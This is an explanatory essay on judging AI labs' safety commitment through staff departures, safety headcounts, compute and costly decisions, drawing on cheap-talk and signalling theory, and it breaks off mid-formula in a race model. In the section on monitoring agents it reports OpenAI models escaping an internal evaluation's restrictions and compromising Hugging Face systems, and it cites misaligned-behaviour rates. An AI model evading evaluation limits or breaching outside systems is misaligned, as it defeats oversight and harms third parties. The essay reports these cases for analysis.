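# Judging AI labs' safety priorities by staffing, departures and spending rather than by public statements

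## What AI labs say about safety and what outsiders can observe

The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called AI labs, all say in published documents that safety is a high priority. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because the labs keep their budgets, internal disputes and unreleased models private. Journalists, researchers and former employees have therefore tried to infer a lab's priorities from who leaves, how many people and how much computing power it assigns to safety, and what it decides when safety costs money. People disagree about how much can be inferred this way.

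Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of why outsiders find it hard to judge a lab's safety priorities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls reducing the risks from its models "a top priority". That version took effect on 8 July 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying the training of its next model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The decision could mean that Anthropic accepted a six-week delay and reassigned staff to act on its stated priority, or that despite this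 priority it had waited until late November to move more than a hundred people it could have put on safety work earlier.

Much of the present oversight of AI rests on the labs' own promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI puts similar duties on the companies that sign it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that these rules leave both the content and the checking of the frameworks to the companies. Gallagher is part of a campaign group, the Midas Project, but less partisan sources describe the arrangement in much the same way. Legislation uses the labs' frameworks "as a source and point of reference", according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*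 (2025), and OpenAI (2026) assembled its document for complying with Californian and European rules from parts of its existing framework. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, by Gallagher's account, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026.

Newer arrangements also rely on trusting the labs. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that several leading labs have signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight.

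### The labs' stated priorities

OpenAI's undated *How we think about safety and alignment* calls safety "core to our mission". Anthropic calls it a "top priority" and says it would strongly consider pausing development or release even when its policy does not require a pause. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it develops its most advanced models "with safety at the forefront". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits the company to releasing its most advanced models only when they meet the standards of its own framework. xAI (2026), the maker of the Grok models, promises "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development".

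A reader cannot tell from these sentences how many people or how much money a lab would commit to safety, or how long a delay it would accept, and the labs keep the right to revise the wording. Google writes of "balancing safety with innovation" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and expects the framework to change substantially. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that he can imagine periods in which the company must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but he does not specify when or how much. OpenAI changed its wording when it restructured as a for-profit business, removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

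Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it proves false or when they abandon it. A costly signal is a statement or act that does make the sender lose something, either at once or when they back down. Most of the statements above are close to cheap talk, though a lab that breaks a published framework may face a fine and some embarrassment. The aim is to judge a lab's safety commitment, meaning how much money, speed or market position it will give up to reduce the risk of harm from its models.

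### What safety work is, and what it competes with

Alignment, the part of safety work closest to the science, means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Researchers look for training methods and checks that still work when the model is more capable than the people supervising it. For instance, OpenAI has trained models to write critiques of other models' answers, which helped human reviewers notice flaws.

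Before a release, labs test what a model can do and how it behaves. Google runs "early warning evaluations", meant to alert it before a model reaches a capability that could cause severe harm. Meta measures risk before and after it adds safeguards. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), a "high risk" rating refers to the model without safeguards. Meta released the model after judging that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

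Safeguards against misuse apply once customers can use the model. Anthropic uses classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, because a thief who copies them has the model without any of the safeguards. Anthropic's stated security measures include planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

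The newest area of safety work is monitoring agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work by people and AI systems, and to use AI to search the logs for problems. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists work on stronger isolation for the environments where the company trains and tests its models.

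All of this work draws on the same pool of staff as capability research, which aims to make models more able rather than safer, so an engineer who spends a week securing a computing cluster can't spend it speeding up the next model. Before the November announcement, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur, they came mainly from three groups: pre-training, which runs the first and largest stage of training; reinforcement learning, which refines the model by rewarding good results; and inference, which runs finished models for users.

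Labs also have limited compute, the computing power they use to train, study and run models. A chip running a safety experiment can't serve a paying customer at the same time. Time is scarce too. Amodei described the delays as "costly" and pointed out that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic is unusually frank about this competition. It publishes its safety goals partly to push itself to do work that would otherwise be hard "to appropriately prioritize and resource", and it acknowledges that this work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

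Some safety work is also good for business, which blurs the line between safety work and ordinary product work. Tom's Hardware reports that on one of OpenAI's internal safety tests for models that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in a misaligned way in 18.8% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. Customers would want that improvement even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. Anthropic's new restricted computing clusters protect the public from the misuse of stolen weights, and they also protect the company's trade secrets from rivals. Safety staff are people whose main job is to reduce harm from models, but one count may include security engineers and another may leave them out, so a count is hard to interpret without its definition.

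### Four kinds of outside evidence

Outsiders have four kinds of evidence to work with, and different people produce each.

| Evidence | What an outsider can see | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | Resignations, dismissals, public letters; attrition, the share of a group of employees who leave in a given period | Former employees, journalists, data firms that follow careers through online profiles |
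| Staff counts | The number of safety staff, and their share of the workforce | Data firms, journalists with sources inside, the labs |
| Compute and money | Pledges, budgets, grants, estimates of what safety teams use | The labs, former employees, journalists |
| Costly decisions | Delayed training, withheld models, refused contracts | The labs, journalists, outside testers |

The labs appear in three of the four rows, so the evidence of "conduct" is often the company's own description. For example, the figure of more than 100 reassigned employees came from Amodei. That figure also lacks a total, which is needed to calculate a safety share, meaning the fraction of staff, compute or money that goes to safety. A hundred people would be a much larger share of a small research department than of a big company. OpenAI did give a fraction in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to a team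 called Superalignment, but readers have since argued about what total that fifth refers to.

Evidence outside the labs' control comes mostly from people who take some risk to produce it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls for more employees who object or resign in public, more investigative reporters, and more experts who can explain what a company has done. He argues that this pressure works because labs fear losing staff who come to think badly of them. Wiblin is advocating this pressure as well as describing it, and people who leave in protest choose what to tell.

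Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, would narrow the gap. Amodei has asked for legislation that would require labs to admit them.

### Sincere, true to its word, and doing enough

People arguing about a lab's record often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the lab is sincere, which is hard for outsiders to judge because they can't observe executives' motives, and those motives can be mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety in the industry are "very genuinely held". He also thinks they suit companies threatened by cheaper competitors. Safety commitment, as defined above, avoids part of this problem because outsiders can in principle see what a company gives up, even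 if they can't see why.

Even when a lab puts its safety promises in writing, it and its critics can disagree about whether it kept them. According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. In a less clear case, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the full safeguards against misalignment that critics believed its framework required for a model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not. No independent body rules on such disputes before a model is released.

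A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it before it falls due, and its compliance record will not show the change. Anthropic's policy used to set the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause if they were missing, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that general commitment. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Outside reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which adds that several of the reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI.

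Whether a lab does enough about safety depends on the size of the danger as well as on the lab. A sincere lab that keeps every promise could still fall short if the problem is harder than its people believe or if its rivals undo its work, and a cynical one might do enough because a law or a large customer required it. Judging whether a lab does enough therefore requires a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first among nine companies, and Axios reports that Anthropic's overall grade was C+.

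Departures, staff counts and spending are mainly evidence of how committed a lab is to safety. They also provide some evidence of whether a lab has kept its promises, where it has named a figure. They provide very little evidence of whether a lab is doing enough, since nobody knows how many researchers or chips the problem needs.

### How much a single event should count

A senior safety researcher's resignation is to be expected at a lab that is not committed to safety, but people also resign from committed labs, so its value as evidence depends on how much its probability differs between the two. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a lab is committed to safety, divided by its probability if the lab is not. A ratio above 1 counts in the lab's favour and a ratio below 1 counts against it. An event with a ratio of exactly 1, however dramatic, carries no information about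 commitment.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Say that some event has a probability of 0.6 at an uncommitted lab and 0.3 at a committed one. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The rule for revising a belief is

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are those of "committed" against "uncommitted". An observer who began with no view either way, at odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1 to 2, so the probability of "uncommitted" has gone from 50 to 67 percent. The same result comes from imagining 100 labs of each kind. The event happens at 60 of the uncommitted and 30 of the committed, and 60 out of 90 is two thirds.

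The observer's initial estimate matters as much as the event. An observer who had put the chance of "uncommitted" at only 20 percent would end at 33 percent and still think the lab was probably committed. Events that are common at both kinds of lab barely change the estimate. At a large company, the probability that "at least one safety researcher left this year" might be 0.9 if the lab is uncommitted and 0.85 if it is committed, so an observer who started at 50 percent would move to about 51 percent.

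Nobody has measured such probabilities for real labs, and there are too few labs to measure them well, so the figures are judgements. Writing them down is still useful because a critic then has to estimate how often the same thing happens at a lab that does care about safety, and a defender has to estimate how often it happens at one that doesn't.

Multiplying the ratios for several events in a row can overstate the evidence. Suppose that the leader of a safety team resigns and the company dissolves the team a month later, and that each event taken alone has a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, which raises the probability of "uncommitted" to 80 percent. That step is valid only if, among labs with the same level of commitment, the first event does not make the second more likely. The correct ratio for the second event always compares how probable it is at each kind of lab once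 the first has occurred. If teams that lose their leader nearly always break up, at committed and uncommitted labs alike, that ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 67 percent.

The same caution applies to good news. Anthropic's delay and its staff transfers came from one decision to raise its safety standards, so they are weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be. Press coverage can also make one event look like several. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is the same Associated Press story as Ortutay's, so both articles report the same delay.

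## The case for judging labs by what they do

Many observers give the labs' safety statements little weight, partly because a lab has nearly the same reasons to say it cares about safety whether or not it does. Customers and regulators are easier on a company they trust, and researchers who worry about the technology are more willing to work there. If labs that care and labs that don't are about equally likely to make a statement, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is little help in telling them apart.

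Some critics add that the labs carry the burden of proof. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that company's account of its views, points out that founders, funders and employees all face strong incentives to speed up, so a claim that they will hold back needs a long justification. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, both former members of OpenAI's board, similarly wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

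Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the point using signalling theory, the study of how people infer hidden facts from what others say and do. A declaration of ethical intent is informative only if the companies that make it behave better than those that don't. Everything else that outsiders can see a company do is also a possible signal, whether or not the company meant it as one. Anthropic seems to accept this principle, since its *Core Views on AI Safety* gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell".

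### Cheap talk and costly acts

The economic theory behind this argument is older than AI labs. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's word. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests agree. If they agree fully, the sender can be precise and the receiver can believe the message. As their interests diverge, only vaguer messages remain believable, and beyond some point the receiver learns nothing.

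A lab's public statements about safety are weak evidence of its commitment, because every lab wants the public's trust whether or not it is committed, while the public wants to trust only the labs that are. Statements are more believable when the lab and its audience want the same outcome. For example, a lab that warns hospitals about a fault in its model shares their interest in avoiding an accident, so they have reason to listen.

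Michael Spence described the alternative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can see an applicant's schooling but not their ability. They can use schooling to identify able applicants even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it takes able applicants less effort than it takes the others. In Spence's numerical example, it took the less able group twice as much effort.

The same proportions work for two hypothetical labs, one committed to safety and one not. Suppose a reputation for commitment is worth 10 units to either lab in sales, recruits and goodwill, and each month of delay before a release costs either lab 4 units in lost sales. The committed lab values each extra month of testing at 2 units, so its net cost is only 2 units a month. A lab that does not match the delay gains no reputation and loses no sales, so it ends at zero.

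| Length of delay | Committed lab | Uncommitted lab | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Nothing, because both labs delay |
| 3 months | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Which lab is committed, because only that one delays |
| 6 months | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 24 = −14 | Nothing, because neither lab delays |

The uncommitted lab will copy any delay shorter than two and a half months, since 4 × 2.5 = 10. The committed lab will accept anything up to five months. Only a delay between those limits tells the two apart. In general, an act separates the labs if

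cost to a committed lab < reward for seeming committed < cost to an uncommitted lab.

A one-month delay costs a lab money, but an observer learns nothing from it about the lab's commitment to safety, so showing that a safety measure was expensive isn't enough. A committed lab may also send no signal because it can't afford one that would work. Rosenstock similarly worries that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

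Whether a delay distinguishes a committed lab from an uncommitted one also depends on how much a reputation for safety is worth. If it becomes worth 15 units, perhaps because a government starts to favour careful suppliers, the uncommitted lab gains 3 units from a three-month delay and will copy it. A delay would then have to last between 3.75 and 7.5 months to distinguish the two. An act that once distinguished labs may therefore stop doing so when investors and officials learn to look for it.

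Nobody knows these quantities for a real lab, and there are more than two kinds of real lab. But the example does show what to ask about anything a lab does: how much the lab gave up to do it, how much it gained by being seen to do it, and whether a lab that cared less would have found it less worthwhile.

### *Decoding Intentions* and the release of Claude

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote mainly for governments trying to read one another's intentions, but one of their three case studies was about private companies. They say the cost of a costly signal can be political, reputational or monetary, and that a sender can incur it in four ways.

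- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that can punish the sender for breaking it. A public promise to test and evaluate AI models is an example.
- Sunk costs are built into the act from the start, as when a company or government invests in large facilities for testing models.
- Installment costs fall due later. Examples are continuing checks on AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their chips.
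- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does next. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow.

These categories describe when a sender gives something up, but they don't show whether an uncommitted lab would do the same. Facilities for testing models also help improve products, and a more interpretable model may sell better, so a lab might invest in either for purely commercial reasons. Tying hands works only if the lab would lose more than it would gain by breaking its promise.

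Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find that last condition hard to meet when the stakes are high. They apply the same four mechanisms to the question of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then break its word, because the gain might be far larger than any damage to its reputation. The state's aims can also change, either because new leaders take charge or because power changes the existing ones. Both problems carry over to companies. A lab's costly act in 2022 is evidence about the lab as it was then, when much less money was at stake.

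The best-known part of *Decoding Intentions* compares two companies. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, which described the risks its testers had found and what the company had done about them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner noted that researchers received the card well, but judged that it had done less to persuade people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had set off a rush among competitors. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

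They contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. They wrote that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the passage. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited.

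Toner was a member of OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the brief. In an email seen by The New York Times and quoted by Futurism, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He also worried about the timing, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and regulators might take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems, according to a person cited in The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report. These objections concern the harm the brief could do to OpenAI, not whether the comparison was right.

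Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. Several people told Bloomberg that, in doing so, he misrepresented directors' views to one another. OpenAI said that this differed significantly from his recollection. The Decoder reports that Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, the brief was a pretext, and removing Toner would have given Altman a majority with which to choose new directors. If Gwern is right, the episode is mainly evidence about a struggle for control rather than about how OpenAI regarded criticism of its safety record.

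The comparison holds up only in part. Amodei has since confirmed the main fact, telling a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, as NDTV reports. He also said the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But how strongly an act signals a lab's priorities depends on what the lab expected to give up at the time. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself intended ChatGPT as a modest "research preview". Anthropic probably expected to give up much less than it did.

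The brief also treats the two companies unevenly. It credits Anthropic for what Anthropic meant to prevent but faults OpenAI for a race that OpenAI had not planned. OpenAI's customers were already widely using the model behind ChatGPT, which is presumably why the company saw less need to run detailed safety tests and publish an account of them. Judging each company by what it could have known makes OpenAI look somewhat better and Anthropic's sacrifice somewhat smaller.

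The public learned mostly afterwards, and from Anthropic, that the company had held Claude back from release. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that selected safety researchers had access from 2022, before Claude was on sale. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant doubted that holding Claude back had done much to prevent a race, since people at OpenAI may have known what it could do. Another replied that building something competitors hear about was still very different from releasing it to the public amid publicity. The reply seems right about Anthropic's commitment, since a lab can make a real sacrifice that fails to achieve its purpose.

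Anthropic had a working product and passed up a chance to be first, which is moderate evidence in its favour. An outsider can't rule out more ordinary reasons, such as a product that wasn't ready or too few chips to serve many users. The comparison is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because a lab might have launched a chatbot on an existing model whether or not it prioritised safety.

### Two ways to look at a safety team

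Revealed preference is related to signalling theory but applies to choices of every kind, not only acts that an audience may be watching. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to study consumers without asking about their feelings. Someone who buys pears when they could have had apples for the same money shows that they prefer pears. The inference depends on knowing what else the buyer could have chosen.

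A lab's choices reveal most about its commitment to safety when its safety team and another team want the same resources. If a lab has enough spare chips to grant only one of two requests, from its safety team or its product team, the decision shows which it valued more at the time. Granting both requests when there are enough chips reveals little. On this view, a lab committed to safety should preserve its safety team's share when chips become scarce or a rival releases a better model, while a less committed lab might be generous when resources are plentiful and take them back when another team needs them. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made an accusation of this kind when he resigned in 2024, saying management would not give the team the resources it had been promised.

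A lab's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its values, so inferring its values from its choices requires knowing what it believes. A lab that cares about safety but thinks its present models are harmless may spend as little on alignment as a lab that doesn't care. Revealed preference also treats a lab as a single agent with stable preferences, which is a strong assumption about a company whose departments compete.

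In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices, titles and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and support whether or not they improve the work. Since the official procedures often get in the way of the work, managers let people depart from them in practice. They avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. A school, for instance, may set a detailed curriculum but rarely check what happens in the classroom.

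A safety team in such an organisation would have a name, a respected leader and a record of publications. It would probably look much like the safety teams at other labs, because all of them face the same outside expectations. But its findings would rarely change a release date, and the company would be more willing to describe the team's work than to let an outsider examine it. This could happen without anyone lying, and the executives who set up the team could sincerely believe in it.

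The two approaches can lead to opposite readings of the same figures. Under revealed preference, a large safety budget counts in a lab's favour. Under Meyer and Rowan's account, it may show only that the lab can afford an impressive department. On that account, better evidence would be a case where the safety team found a problem and the company changed its plans in response. A lab whose small safety team can stop a release might be more committed than a lab whose large team can't.

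An outsider who knew only OpenAI's legal structure would have badly overestimated the power of its old board. A non-profit's board controlled the company, and the directors' chief duty was to see that AI was developed safely. Yet the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Toner, whose account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. When the directors used their most important power in November 2023 and dismissed Altman, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days.

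### Collecting the gaps between words and acts

Several campaign groups apply the argument by keeping lists. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* pairs statements by AI companies and their leaders with their later conduct, under the headings "What They Say" and "What They Do". Some pairs set a company's support for regulation against its lobbying. ControlAI presents the entries as evidence that the companies don't always do what they say. The lists are useful because companies have little reason to remind people of old promises, and a single mismatch is easy to forget.

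Each entry has to be judged separately, though, and some are better supported than others. One reports a promise that Anthropic would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities. ControlAI contrasts this with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". Anthropic's own words put the act beyond dispute, but the promise is harder to establish. Participants in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online discussion that followed the release of the earlier Claude 3, traced it to private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said that Amodei had committed to not "meaningfully" advancing the frontier. Others had got a similar impression from senior staff, although one participant noted that nobody had quotes.

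The entry is therefore partly fair. If the accounts are accurate, Anthropic let people who worried about an AI race believe something its later releases contradicted, and those people have a legitimate complaint. But the entry reads as though Anthropic had made a flat public commitment, and the reported wording left room to argue about what counts as a meaningful advance.

In a weaker entry, ControlAI quotes Altman's remark that if AI development went badly it could mean "lights out for all of us". The column for what he did contains his later claims that his worst fear is the effect on industry and that highly capable AI will change the world less than people think. Both columns contain statements, so the entry records a change of tone and no conduct. The prediction about the world is also compatible with the original remark, since a person can believe that the worst case is catastrophic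 and the likely case is mild. The change in what he calls his worst fear is harder to reconcile and may deserve criticism, but it is still a comparison between statements that committed him to nothing.

The entry on OpenAI's structure is stronger. ControlAI notes that OpenAI said being a non-profit kept it accountable to humanity, while Altman told shareholders that the company might become a for-profit corporation. Altman had only raised the possibility when ControlAI recorded it, but OpenAI later restructured.

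ControlAI lists broken promises but not kept ones, so even if every entry is fair, a reader can't work out how often companies keep their word. A company that makes many specific promises also has more that it could break than one that makes none. To compare labs fairly, someone would have to list all of each lab's promises, then check what happened to every one.

### When conduct is good evidence

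A lab's conduct is good evidence of its commitment to safety only if outsiders can see it, an uncommitted lab would lose more than it gained by acting the same way, and other motives don't explain it equally well. Many decisions don't meet the first condition. A lab that quietly cancels a dangerous product or skips a test leaves no public trace. Outsiders see the decisions that a company announces, that someone leaks, or that end in an accident.

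Outsiders can't easily judge how much an act costs a lab, even when the act is public. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. A three-month delay costs a lab little if the product wasn't ready, and outsiders seldom know whether it was.

The biggest difficulty in judging labs by their actions is that they may have motives other than safety, since restraint can be good publicity. In 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation rose sharply after the warning, and that two months later it added some guardrails and put the model on sale. If withholding a model raises a company's value, a lab that is not committed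 to safety also has a reason to do it. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a committed lab would hold a model back until the safeguards were ready. The sequence of events fits both explanations. To choose between them, an observer would need to know how much revenue Anthropic turned down during those two months and how much the added safeguards reduced the danger.

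## The case that staffing and spending mislead outsiders

Labs and their defenders raise two objections to judging a lab by its staff numbers and budgets. The first is that outsiders will undercount a lab's safety work if much of it happens outside the teams with "safety" in their names. The second is that even an exact count would reflect how much competition a lab faces as well as how much it cares about safety, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

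### Safety as everyone's job

When labs break up a safety team, they tend to say that its work will continue elsewhere in the company, which would make the team's size a poor measure of that work. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI. A spokesman said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned, and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

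A reasonable argument supports such statements. A separate safety team may find a flaw in a model and have neither the authority nor the knowledge of the code to fix it, while a researcher who sits with the people training the model can change it that week. Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations also supports the argument, because if some safety departments exist mainly for show, closing one may do very little harm.

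Safety work also turns into ordinary engineering over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They wanted a way to teach goals that are hard to write in code. Labs now use later versions of the method to make chatbots helpful, and an outsider counting safety staff would probably leave out many of the engineers who work on them.

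Some safety work leaves no public trace. A lab that described exactly how its model could help someone make a biological weapon would be helping that person, and a security team has similar reasons to keep quiet. Counting safety papers would miss the months that Amodei says Anthropic spent trying to stop its classifiers from blocking harmless biology questions. He says this in a reply to a critic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

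OpenAI gave its fullest answer the day after Leike publicly explained his resignation. Leike had written that safety had taken second place to products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by describing work across the whole company, citing the effort to release GPT-4 safely, monitoring for abuse, and a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" and a tight loop between testing and improvement. They argued that because nobody has a proven plan for building AI as capable as people, evidence from real systems should help guide the work. They promised research on several timescales but emphasized testing the models they had over theory about future ones.

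If Altman and Brockman are right, much of a lab's safety spending will be in its product and engineering budgets, and a small team for long-term theory may be a sensible choice. Their disagreement with Leike was therefore partly scientific. Superalignment's premise was that supervising systems more capable than people is a separate problem that researchers must start on well before such systems exist. Altman and Brockman accepted that this problem was hard and unsolved, but they did not say who would now work on it or with how much compute, which was the substance of Leike's complaint.

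### What would count against the claim

If it is stated loosely, the claim that everyone at a lab works on safety fits any staffing figure. The lab can say it is investing in safety if the safety team grows, and that the work has moved elsewhere if the team shrinks. A lab that had cut its safety work could say the same thing, so the claim gives outsiders almost no evidence about whether the work was moved or cut.

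A lab could make the claim specific enough to test. Any of these findings would count against it:

- A year after the lab dissolves a safety team, most of its members have left or work on capability research.
- Research that no current product needs has stopped. Product teams have commercial reasons to reduce abuse and errors, but little reason to study the supervision of systems that nobody has built.
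- The lab cannot name an occasion when an ordinary product team delayed a release over a safety problem.
- Under the lab's own definition of safety work, the total amount of staff time or compute fell after the reorganisation.

Outsiders can investigate the first of these through online career profiles and interviews, though they still have to decide what counts as safety work. For the rest, they mostly need the lab's help. Labs can produce such totals, as Anthropic did when it published one for research compute. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus for investors did not disclose what it spends on safety research. OpenAI published no before-and-after total when it dissolved Superalignment.

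Labs also cite staffing and spending figures when these favour them, as OpenAI did when it launched Superalignment and Anthropic did with its November transfers. If creating a team is evidence of commitment, closing it must be some evidence against commitment. The strength of that evidence depends on where the people and the work went, and a lab that knows this can publish it.

### Two labs with the same safety share

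Even if outsiders could count safety work perfectly and found that two labs each gave it 10 percent of their compute, the labs might still differ greatly in how much they care about safety.

Suppose a careful lab has close rivals. The first percentage point of compute it gives to safety is worth 60 units to it, the second 30, the third 20, and the nth 60/n. The value falls because the lab does the most useful projects first. Each point also loses the lab 6 units through slower progress and lost sales. The lab adds points until the next one would lose it more than it gains. The tenth point is worth 60 / 10 = 6 units, so the lab stops at 10 percent.

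A less careful lab values the first point at only 20 units. But it has no close rivals, so each point costs it just 2 units. Its tenth point is worth 20 / 10 = 2, and it stops at 10 percent as well. In general,

safety share in percent = value of the first point / cost of each point.

| Lab | Value of first point | Cost of each point | Safety share | Total cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, close rivals | 60 | 6 | 10% | 60 |
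| Less careful, no close rivals | 20 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| Careful, no close rivals | 60 | 2 | 30% | 60 |
| Less careful, close rivals | 20 | 6 | 3.3% | 20 |

Economists call this an identification problem. An outsider sees only the share devoted to safety and wants to work out both how careful the lab is and how much pressure it is under, but many combinations of the two could produce the same share. Measuring the share more accurately would not help. Comparing shares could even rank labs in the wrong order, because a careful lab under heavy pressure may devote less to safety than a careless lab under none.

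The careful lab in the example shows more commitment to safety because it gives up three times as much for the same 10 percent. An outsider who knew how much each lab gives up per percentage point could multiply that by the share and tell the labs apart, but the labs themselves may not know that amount accurately.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how far competitive pressure alone can lead teams to cut safety, using a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

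Every team rates a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by a lead of d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − d. By doing so it would win, with a probability of about s − d that no disaster follows. If it accepts defeat, its expected result is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever

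s − d > s × (1 − e), or equivalently s > d / e.

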